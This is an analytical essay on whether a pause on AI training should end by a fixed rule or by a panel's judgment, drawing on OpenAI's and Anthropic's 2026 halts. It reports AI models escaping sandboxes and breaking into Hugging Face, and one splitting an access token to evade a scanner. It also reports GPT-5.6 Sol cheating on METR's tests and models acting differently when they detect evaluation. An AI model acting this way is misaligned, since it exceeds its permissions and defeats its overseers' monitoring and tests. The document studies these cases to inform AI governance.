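No state has yet had to lift an international pause on AI training, but OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their own work in 2026. In each of the four cases below, the company itself judged when it could resume.

| Work halted | Trigger | Condition for restarting | Length | Outside involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Its models broke into Hugging Face's systems | Sufficient safeguards | Two weeks | CrowdStrike helped to validate the findings about the incident |
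| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The break-in, and signs that a new model might be a highly capable hacker | New security requirements and more evidence of alignment | Until 28 August | None announced for the restart |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | Confidence in additional safeguards | 11 days, until 1 October | METR and Redwood Research had found flaws but had not verified the repairs |
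| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | No incident | A higher standard of alignment and security | At least six weeks, from November to January | Evaluators work inside the company, with no announced say over the restart |

The first two halts followed an incident in July, when OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability got onto the internet and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had a general commitment to slow or stop when it could not sufficiently safeguard a system, and it describes the pause as acting on that commitment. Its written safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, also applied to its new model Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the policy required slower development until the right safeguards were in place. Both conditions are standards, since someone must decide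 which safeguards are sufficient or right.

OpenAI worked out much of the detail during the halt. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how staff first stopped models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. Over the following weeks, the company defined requirements for isolating untrusted code, separating networks and monitoring what models do. It also halted reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success) for two weeks on models meant for release.

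A single pause thus led to many small decisions to resume, and OpenAI responded by writing more specific requirements. Kaplow's analysis would lead us to expect this, because the workloads kept raising the same questions about containment. OpenAI treats alarms similarly. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security breach is false.

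The condition for the largest run was less specific. On 18 August, OpenAI said it wanted to validate its safeguards and establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding, but it did not say how much evidence would be enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the run restarted ten days later, once the new safety and security requirements were in place, while some smaller experiments remained on hold. An outsider could ask whether OpenAI had isolated its networks, but would have had no way to check whether it had enough evidence of alignment.

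News reports differ on when the September pause began. NDTV dates the incident to 2 September. The Tribune quotes OpenAI's statement that it resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, which puts the start on 20 September. If both dates were right, OpenAI would have waited 18 days after the incident before pausing, so the 2 is probably a misprint for 20. Reports also differ on the cause. OpenAI cites a research model that exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, while Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* connects the pause with agents that exceeded their instructions on US government websites.

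According to Teknisk Ukeblad, OpenAI said it would not resume until it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. It then set teams of AI agents to attack its research environment. The Tribune reports that the agents escaped from their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and that OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they had used. The test was serious, but OpenAI designed it, ran it and decided when the repairs were good enough.

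The outside evidence is less reassuring. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research had reviewed OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one flaw they found could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

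The pause reported in KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* was OpenAI's second in three months, and the company expects to need more. Resuming is therefore already a recurring decision for a single company. Both pauses involved models getting out of environments that should have contained them, so a lasting rule on containment might have been worth writing after the first. These pauses are a poorer guide to ending a global pause, because OpenAI could find and repair holes in its network within weeks, whereas Lifland expects the science of controlling superintelligence to take many years.

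Anthropic's delay is closer to a pause for research. UA.News reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, because the company had decided to require more alignment and security than it then had. Smaller research projects continued. Amodei says that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with progress by January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or can check the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides what "satisfied" means. The article does accept that Anthropic postponed something, because the company's share prospectus in October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

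These halts covered particular kinds of work. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported in late November that neither company had announced a general suspension of releases, though people at both were discussing whether to stop training more advanced models. Anthropic had also temporarily suspended some tests that gave its models internet access.

Anthropic chose a rule for a delay that will recur with each new frontier model. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that the company will wait 14 days before it uses such a model to help build its successors, and that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. People inside the company can easily check whether 14 days have passed. But the waiting period exempts work on alignment, security and safety, so even this simple rule relies on a standard to separate that work from capabilities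 research. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic draws that line.

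## What does it cost to write a resumption rule or to apply a standard?

Before the parties to the hypothetical treaty could sign a detailed rule for raising the cap from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, somebody would have to find out what evidence shows that training is safe. They would also have to build tests that produce this evidence, define the terms, and persuade rival governments to accept the result. This work is the promulgation cost. A panel applying a standard would do much of the same work later, and it would then count as application cost. Nobody has yet written such a rule, so the best guide to its cost is the time and staff that companies and governments have spent on smaller projects of this kind.

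### Finding out what would show safety

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a proposal that builds on Pachocki's idea of a common ceiling. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, and that perplexity would help set common benchmarks.

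Both measures need work before a treaty could use them. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's scores, because they come from the company's internal code. A treaty body could solve the verification problem by collecting its own sample of text, keeping it secret from every developer and testing all the models on it. This still wouldn't measure how much a model gains from reasoning for longer.

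Monitoring is harder to test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. To measure it, testers need examples of behaviour they already know is unsafe, and OpenAI got some of these by accident. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods, which staff had begun to use internally. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox to post code to a public site. On another task, a scanner blocked the model for using an access token, so it split the token into two pieces and reassembled them later.

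OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this kind of behaviour. The company suspended access, built new tests from the failures, and replayed a small set of the original tasks with a new monitor. The monitor caught considerably more of the bad behaviour than before, and OpenAI judged what it missed to be low in severity. The company concluded that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior." Someone writing a resumption rule a year earlier would have had little reason to include a test for split tokens.

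The cost of all this research is hard to estimate because it overlaps with the research that people want a pause for. But most of it should not be counted as a cost of the rule, because *k* is only the difference in cost between a rule and a standard, and the parties need to know how to control advanced models under either one. A rule adds the work of turning that knowledge into measurements and pass marks that an official can check.

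### Building tests that work

Even carefully built tests often contain mistakes. In 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks from an older programming benchmark to make a more reliable version. The result, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks, each with automated tests that check the answer. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these tasks, chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

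The audit did not use a random sample, so the 59.4 per cent fault rate may not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks were perfect, about 82 of the 500, or 16 per cent, would be faulty. If 16 of the 100 points in the treaty's simple rule depended on similarly faulty tests, a model that did everything right would score 84, short of the required 90.

Mathematics has clearer answers than software, but the research group Epoch AI still had to correct much of FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all the problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43.

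Checking takes a lot of work but is not especially expensive by the standards of frontier AI. If three specialists each spent a day on every item in a 5,000-item safety battery, the work would take 15,000 working days, or about 68 person-years. At $300,000 per person-year, it would cost roughly $20 million, about one-fifteenth of the $300 million assumed earlier for the extra cost of a rule.

Safety tests often have no answer key. A second programmer can confirm the solution to a programming task, but a model may behave well in a safety test because it has detected the test. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions earlier research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety evaluator, showing that models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Hiring more specialists to check the test items would not fix this. Rule-writers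 would need a way to tell whether a model had recognised the test, and they would have to validate that method too.

### Defining the terms

Legislators have struggled even to define which models their laws cover. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, compares five definitions from three measures: an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023, two versions of California's bill S.B. 1047, and the EU's AI Act. The executive order defined models broadly by their dangerous capabilities and required the Department of Commerce to write a technical definition. Until the department did so, the order covered general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

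Legislators revising S.B. 1047 shifted their concern from missing dangerous models to regulating too many. The version that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The second test would have caught models that became dangerous with less compute. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced this test with a requirement that training also cost more than $100 million. As computing became cheaper, the revised version would have exempted models that used a great deal of compute but cost less than the limit. It also needed a separate threshold for models made by further training an existing one.

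A resumption rule would raise the same questions. The simple rule for the hypothetical treaty applies to "a model that a developer has trained under the cap", and its drafters would have to say whether a developer that trains a model up to the cap and then retrains it on safety examples may count only the first stage. A few lawyers could write a definition in weeks. Agreeing on one takes longer because each version helps some developers and hurts others.

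Legislators can delegate some of this work to agencies. *Legal Considerations* explains that agencies know more about the subject and can usually update regulations more easily than legislatures can amend statutes, though courts can strike regulations down on grounds that would not apply to a statute. The treaty's technical body could take the agency's role, which would make the treaty quicker to negotiate. The body would still have to write the definitions, so the parties would save money only on terms that never mattered.

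### Getting governments to agree

The EU has spent years trying to turn the general duties in its AI Act into something companies can follow. The Act called for a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models by 2 May 2025. The European Commission began the drafting at the end of September 2024, with thirteen independent experts in charge and around 1,000 participants, and published the code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late. If each participant spent ten days on it at $1,000 a day, their time cost $10 million. (The number of days and the daily rate are guesses.)

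After nine months of drafting, the code still had no test that a model could pass or fail. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the code's safety chapter with eight other laws, bills and voluntary frameworks. The measures they share are writing and publishing a safety framework, and assessing and reducing risks. CSIS finds much less agreement on scope. American state bills define catastrophe by large numbers of deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, while the EU also counts harm to rights and the environment. One developer may have to satisfy both definitions, as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* tries to do for California's law and the EU's.

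Technical standards, which are closer to the kind of rule a treaty would need, have taken longer still. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them for high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, by April 2025. They were not ready in time, and in 2026 the EU postponed the duties they were meant to support. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, sixteen months and a year later than the original ones. Companies could keep selling their systems in the meantime, but under a pause, late tests would keep training halted until somebody finished them or the parties lost patience.

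Agreement is also hard to reach on who should do the checking, even within a single U.S. state. As CSIS recounts, California's legislators added a duty to hire outside evaluators to S.B. 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the bill became law. New York's legislators dropped a similar duty from the RAISE Act, while Illinois kept one in S.B. 315. The United States and China could not drop the question as California and New York did, because they would have to settle it before either could trust the other's test results.

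Some of the bargaining may happen before any treaty. OpenAI wants international standards with shared definitions of high-quality evidence, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, the blogger thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A treaty could borrow that body's standards, though governments outside the United States might not accept a test that three American companies wrote for themselves.

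### What a panel would have to examine

A panel that had to decide whether training was safe would probably ask each developer for a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, extends the idea to training. The company believes developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It sees full safety cases as a goal to work towards, because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

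OpenAI's guidelines give some idea of the work involved. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists checks of training data by AI agents and people, repeated test attacks on the sandboxes, and records of agents' activity that nobody can alter. Under the guidelines, the developer should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set the levels at which such recognition blocks the run.

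The developer then has to defend its argument. As 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another staff member looks for weaknesses in the case and writes a dissenting report, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each can veto the run. Auditors need enough access to check the evidence. If someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the developer must be ready to pause every affected run. A panel that approved training on this basis would therefore have to keep checking after the cap had risen.

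thezvi doubts that even the full list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. If he is right, a panel could not avoid the research needed for a rule by asking developers for a safety case, because they would not yet know how to write a convincing one.

These procedures are expensive, but much of the expense is the same under a rule or a standard. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the inference compute (the computing needed to run a model) that it covers. If a training run used $500 million of monitored inference, monitoring would add $100 million. A detailed rule would surely require monitoring too, so the $100 million would drop out of *e*. That leaves the cost of arguing over whether the monitoring is good enough.

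### The price of outside review

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the assessors' access to unreleased models, source code, training data and staff. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the company's alignment tests, and both sides intend a second visit of about eight weeks in 2027.

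Apollo's work adds up to two person-years, which would cost about $1 million at an assumed $500,000 per person-year. Ten reviews of that size would cost $10 million, less than half the $25 million assumed earlier as the extra cost of approving one training run under a standard. If outside review were the main expense, that assumption would be too high, and a rule would need more approvals to recover the cost of writing it.

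But these reviews are much narrower than a decision to end a pause. Apollo will examine four claims about whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether anyone would notice. METR's first assessment covers one training run. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, and thezvi points out that none of the four assessors will check whether the company follows its own safety practices. A treaty panel would have to ask such questions of every developer in several countries, and some of those countries would regard the inspectors as spies.

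The assessors may also spend much of their time negotiating for access. thezvi quotes Mikita Balesni, who recently left OpenAI, recalling that outside auditors bargained for small improvements in access even though Altman had publicly promised access like an employee's. A treaty could reduce this bargaining by specifying access in advance, even if it left the final decision to a panel's judgment.

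### If the decision is made only once

When a pause ends in a single decision, experts do much the same work under a rule or a standard. A standard saves money mainly by letting the panel wait and examine only the situation that arises. Suppose three approaches to controlling advanced AI look promising when the parties sign the treaty, and building and validating tests for each would cost $60 million. A rule that covered all three would cost $180 million. If developers eventually relied on only one, a panel applying a standard could spend $60 million and save $120 million.

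Experts who work later can also learn from failures. OpenAI turned its model's escape into a test, but it learned of the escape by running the model. A panel deciding whether to allow training at 10^26 FLOP could study only smaller models, because nobody would have trained one at that scale yet. Waiting makes the panel's work easier if research on smaller models carries over to larger ones, which no one can be sure of in advance.

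Late work is also more likely to be hurried. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had to rebuild its research environments while its training plans were on hold, and Help Net Security reports significant costs and delays. A panel would face similar pressure from developers with data centres ready to use. By then, governments would also know whose companies stood to gain from a favourable decision. When they sign the treaty, they may not yet know which country's developers will be ready first, which should make it easier to agree on a neutral test. But if they insist on agreeing on every number before signing, they may never get a treaty.

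Waiting for a decision could easily cost more than the experts. Suppose developers have $20 billion of chips with no other use, and the chips lose a fifth of their value each year. If a contested hearing takes three months longer than checking a rule, the delay costs $1 billion, over eight times the $120 million saved by not writing tests in advance. If the chips can earn enough running existing models in the meantime to cover most of that loss, the standard may be cheaper. A panel could also start its review well before anyone was ready to train, but it would then do much the same work as rule writers, at much the same time.

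## Does a fixed test or a judgment make more mistakes?

The cheaper option may still be the wrong choice if it leads to more mistakes. Lawyers often say that rules are over- and under-inclusive because their drafters must draw a line before seeing the cases, whereas a judge applying a standard can fit each decision to the facts. On this view, the treaty's required score of 90 would keep some safe training halted and let some dangerous training start, and a panel of scientists would make fewer mistakes of both kinds.

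*The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) examines this trade-off with an example about airline pilots. The regulator wants pilots to retire when the expected harm from accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training replacements. It could forbid people to fly commercial aircraft after they turn 60, forbid anyone to fly who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident, or publish tables of disqualifying combinations of age, experience, flying hours, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements. These three options correspond to the treaty's simple rule, standard and complex rule, respectively.

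The age limit would ground many pilots who could fly safely, and it might let some keep flying who should have stopped. The ban on unreasonable risk sounds closer to what the regulator wants, but officials would disagree about what is unreasonable. The tables might separate safe pilots from dangerous ones quite well, but they would be hard to use. Diver warns that making a law more precise may only replace what he calls misapplication, where an official misreads a vague law, with what he calls misspecification, where the drafter of a precise law puts the line in the wrong place.

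The Federal Aviation Administration adopted its age limit of 60 for airline pilots in 1959, while admitting that the data didn't show at what age flying became dangerous. The pilots' union fought the rule for two decades, and Congress then ordered a medical study. The study panel found no convincing medical evidence for 60 or any other age. But it examined a wide range of medical and simulator tests, found none that predicted a pilot's decline well enough to replace age, and concluded that the rule should stay. Congress raised the limit to 65 in 2007. Judgment might not have helped much, because a doctor deciding whether a particular pilot posed an unreasonable risk would have had to rely on the same inadequate tests.

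### Comparing like with like

Kaplow's distinction between timing and detail applies to the pilots too. The age limit is crude because it depends on one fact, but a standard can be just as crude in practice. If busy examiners decided that every pilot over 60 posed an unreasonable risk, the standard would ground the same people as the age limit and would also require a hearing for each of them. In principle, if we know what an examiner would decide for every combination of facts, we can write those decisions down beforehand as a rule.

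That argument assumes that the drafters know as much as the examiner. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, notes that even complex rules sometimes omit facts that later matter, because drafters write them before the cases arise. One such fact was that OpenAI's model split an access token in two. The panel's main advantage over the complex rule therefore comes from what people learn between the signing and the decision. If they learn little, the panel has little more information than the drafters had and can still make mistakes in weighing it.

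### How a fixed test goes wrong

Like age, a score on a safety battery is a proxy, and it can fail because the battery doesn't cover the danger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the companies scored near zero on committing to look for previously unknown risks, because their policies concentrated on known categories such as weapons and hacking. If the same companies helped write the treaty's battery, it would probably have the same gap. A dangerous model could then pass every item, which would lead to an unsafe resumption. A battery can also reject a safe model, for instance because of faulty answer keys like those OpenAI found in its programming benchmark, and so cause needless delay.

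Unsafe resumption becomes more likely once developers know the test. Korobkin imagines a law against noise above 100 decibels after ten at night. A selfish person will play his stereo at 99 decibels right next to a sleeping neighbour. More considerate people may also start to think 99 decibels is acceptable because the law permits it. Similarly, a developer whose model scores 91 may see no reason to make it safer.

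Developers can exploit a pass mark without cheating. Suppose, for illustration, that the pass mark is 90, a model is only safe enough to deserve 85, and chance variation in testing has a standard deviation of 3 points. The model then has about a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the developer trains and submits 20 versions that are no safer, the chance that at least one passes is about 62 per cent, assuming that luck affects each version independently. The treaty could limit each developer to one attempt a year, or keep the test items secret. But the more the parties keep secret, the less developers can plan their research around the test, and being able to plan was a large part of the case for having a rule.

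Models may cheat on tests too. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software setup. On one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

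The estimate of Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts. METR normally counts cheating as failure. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports a third estimate, which leaves the attempts out.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
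| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these estimates robust. Few of its tasks are long enough to distinguish between very capable models. METR (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and according to The Decoder, only five would take 16 hours or more. Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated made the shortage worse, because they included attempts at some of the most informative tasks (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

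A treaty might allow a higher cap only if the best existing model had a time horizon below 40 hours, on the theory that such a model is too weak to do much damage by itself. Sol would qualify if cheating counted as failure, but not under either of the other methods. The drafters could avoid a legal dispute by naming the method in the treaty, but everyone might then agree on a figure that was badly wrong. Counting cheating as failure could lead to an unsafe resumption, because a model that cheats on a task may also be able to do it honestly, and skill at finding exploits may itself be dangerous. Counting it as success could cause needless delay, because getting the answer by cheating doesn't prove that the model could have done the work.

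Buntz reports that METR was still able to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research work, and could not fully automate AI research. This is good evidence for the value of judgment, because when its usual measurement failed, METR could draw on Sol's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk, which OpenAI had provided. But METR was under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post, so outsiders have to trust both organisations. Measurement also remains difficult. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

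In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI encountered the problem of models recognising safety tests. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written principles against deception before acting. They then looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, in more than 180 environments very different from those used in training. After the training, the rate of these actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

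However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less common, so they couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests. If a treaty had allowed training to resume once covert actions fell below 1 per cent, o3 would have passed. The parties wouldn't have known how it behaved when it thought nobody was checking, so here too the likely error is resuming training when it isn't safe.

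We can't tell from the study how large that error would be. Schoen and colleagues used covert actions as a stand-in for scheming, the secret pursuit of goals that developers don't want, and did not study a model that pretends to share its developers' goals to get through training. They could also see awareness only when a model expressed it in readable language, which future models may not do.

A panel would see the same misleading scores. It could give them less weight, but it would have to guess how much less. The Decoder reports METR's warning that fewer visible faults in future models could mean that the models have learned to evade detection. If the rate of covert actions fell again, to 0.1 per cent, panel members could reasonably disagree about whether this was good news or a reason to worry.

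### How judgment goes wrong

Officials can reach different answers from the same evidence. Diver describes how the US Comptroller of the Currency, who licensed national banks, relied for years on broad factors such as a proposed bank's management, its earning prospects and the needs of the community, with little indication of how much each factor counted. In 1980, a Senate committee criticised the office because its own reviewers often disagreed and several of its economic forecasts had been far off. The approval rate rose from 18 per cent in 1967 to 66 per cent in 1973, fell to 45 per cent in 1977 and rose to 88 per cent in 1980.

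Those swings don't measure error, since the economy and the office's policy both changed. Diver defends the vague standard because a new bank's effects depend on many local conditions that a precise rule would probably get wrong. He thinks licensing generally calls for less precise law than prohibition does, since the official has to predict something large and complicated. Deciding whether to resume AI training requires that kind of prediction. But inconsistent decisions can err in either direction, and if developers can keep applying, the errors will tend towards unsafe resumption, because one mistaken approval is enough to restart training.

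Adding experts helps only if they make different mistakes. If nine panel members each have a 70 per cent chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time. If all nine rely on the same mistaken assumption, the majority will do no better than a single member.

AI experts have made shared mistakes before. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of prediction) to forecast progress in AI. The experts gave an 8.6 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on other AI benchmarks in the tournament, which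 makes bad luck a less likely explanation.

A panel with the same blind spot might underestimate what a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could do, and allow an unsafe resumption. If it instead underestimated progress in safety research, it would cause needless delay. Predicting a benchmark result three years ahead is different from judging evidence about a model that already exists. A rule would not avoid expert error, because the same sort of experts would have to write it, using older evidence.

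Many of the best-informed advisers would also have an interest in the answer. Korobkin describes experiments in which people read the same facts about a lawsuit and thought the facts favoured whichever side they played. Many of the people who understand frontier training best work for companies that want to do more of it. They could give honest advice and still lean towards resuming training before it is safe. A safety researcher whose grant lasts as long as the pause might lean towards needless delay.

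Korobkin thinks that officials can misuse both rules and standards, but that mistakes in applying a rule are more obvious and therefore easier to correct on appeal. Anyone with the treaty and the test report could see the mistake if an official certified a failing score of 84 as a pass, whereas critics of a panel that called a serious risk acceptable would have to argue about the science. This advantage only matters if somebody can hear the appeal before training starts.

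Korobkin also discusses hindsight bias, in which people who know that an accident happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This bias distorts judgments about past conduct, so it wouldn't directly affect a panel's decision about future training. But panel members would know that the public might judge them with this bias after a disaster, which would give them a reason to wait too long.

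Recent events can bias a panel's judgment, because people overestimate the likelihood of things that come easily to mind. A panel might delay needlessly if it met a month after something like the Hugging Face break-in, and might be too willing to restart if it met after five years without an incident.

Existing company policies leave much room for commercial pressure. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and that it was unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors. If each company accepts any risk that its rivals already take, they can all drift to a level of risk that none would have accepted at the start, and resume training when it is unsafe. The study assessed written commitments, so a cautious company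 with a vague policy would still have scored badly.

### Can a rule bind the people who wrote it?

Future temptation is a reason to prefer a rule even if a panel with good intentions would make fewer mistakes. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) with the example of a flood plain. A government doesn't want people to build houses there, so it says it won't pay for flood defences. But people expect the government to protect the houses once they exist, so they build. The government ends up with the houses and the bill for the defences, and it would have done better if it had been unable to change its mind.

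Data centres could have the same effect during a pause as the houses. If developers expect a panel to give in to pressure, they may build large data centres while training is halted, and the cost of leaving the chips idle will add to that pressure. If they believed that training would stay halted until a model scored 90, building early would be a worse investment. The rule would therefore reduce unsafe resumptions partly by reducing the pressure to resume.

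This works only if people expect the rule to last, and the people who wrote it can usually repeal it. If a government repeatedly breaks its own tax rules, investors stop believing its promises, so it has a reason to follow the rules. When a pause ends only once, the parties may face no later decision in which their reputation would matter. One of the main arguments for a rule is therefore weaker when the decision is rare.

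A company's promise to itself is especially easy to withdraw. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards for its models. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while others carried on without strong protections, and that a company might be unable to meet some of the strictest requirements on its own.

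Those may be good reasons, but a company giving in to competition would probably offer the same ones. Before this change, Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. They point out that outsiders can't easily tell a legitimate update from a retreat unless companies publish and explain their changes. Anthropic did explain this one, and having made the pledge gave it more to explain. After dropping the pledge, the company still postponed its next model in November, though no such promise required it to.

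A treaty can bind its parties more firmly if neither can change the rule alone. Suppose that each of two governments has a 20 per cent chance each year of wanting to lift a pause early. If both have to agree, and their wishes are independent, the pause has a 4 per cent chance of ending early in any one year and about a 34 per cent chance over ten years. But the same commercial and military pressures would probably affect both governments. If they always wanted to restart in the same years, the chance over ten years would be about 89 per cent. Requiring agreement would also matter much less if either government could simply withdraw from the treaty.

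The parties could get some of the same protection under a standard by choosing a panel that faces less temptation. They might appoint members for long fixed terms and bar them from working for AI developers afterwards. Governments could still dismiss or ignore the panel, just as they could repeal a rule, though either would be hard to do quietly.

A binding rule can also lead to an unsafe resumption. If the treaty says that the cap rises when a model scores 90, the parties have promised to allow training even if someone discovers a serious gap in the tests the week before. They could instead make the score necessary but not sufficient, like the conditions in the *Statement on Superintelligence*. That protects against a bad test, but resuming would then depend on the parties' judgment, so they could still delay needlessly.

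## How do catastrophic stakes change the choice?

Kaplow's cost comparison is enough to choose between a rule and a standard when both would lead to the same decisions, but a fixed test and a panel of scientists would probably lead to different mistakes. If one of those mistakes could cause a catastrophe, the harm may matter far more than the legal costs. People disagree sharply about how large that harm is and whether waiting has serious downsides.

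Suppose there is a chance *q* that training is unsafe when somebody asks to resume it. The resumption condition lets through a fraction *a* of unsafe cases and blocks a fraction *b* of safe ones. If an unsafe resumption costs *U* and a needless delay costs *D*, the expected loss from mistakes is

*qaU* + (1 − *q*)*bD*.

The better form is the one with the lower total of this loss and the legal costs in Kaplow's model.

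### A worked example

Suppose the chance that training is unsafe is 20 per cent, an unsafe resumption causes a loss of 1,000 units, and a needless delay causes a loss of 10. The treaty's rule lets through 2 per cent of unsafe cases and blocks 40 per cent of safe ones. A panel applying the standard lets through 5 per cent of unsafe cases but blocks only 15 per cent of safe ones. All of these figures are illustrative.

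Under the rule, the expected loss is 4 units from unsafe resumption (0.2 × 0.02 × 1,000) and 3.2 units from needless delay (0.8 × 0.4 × 10), for a total of 7.2. Under the standard, the two losses are 10 and 1.2, for a total of 11.2. Never resuming training has an expected loss of 8 units, so the rule is slightly better than a permanent ban and the standard is worse. Resuming without any test has an expected loss of 200 units.

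The ranking changes with the cost of a catastrophe.

| Cost of an unsafe resumption | Rule | Standard | Never resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 8 |
| 333 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 11.2 | 8 |
| 2,000 | 11.2 | 21.2 | 8 |

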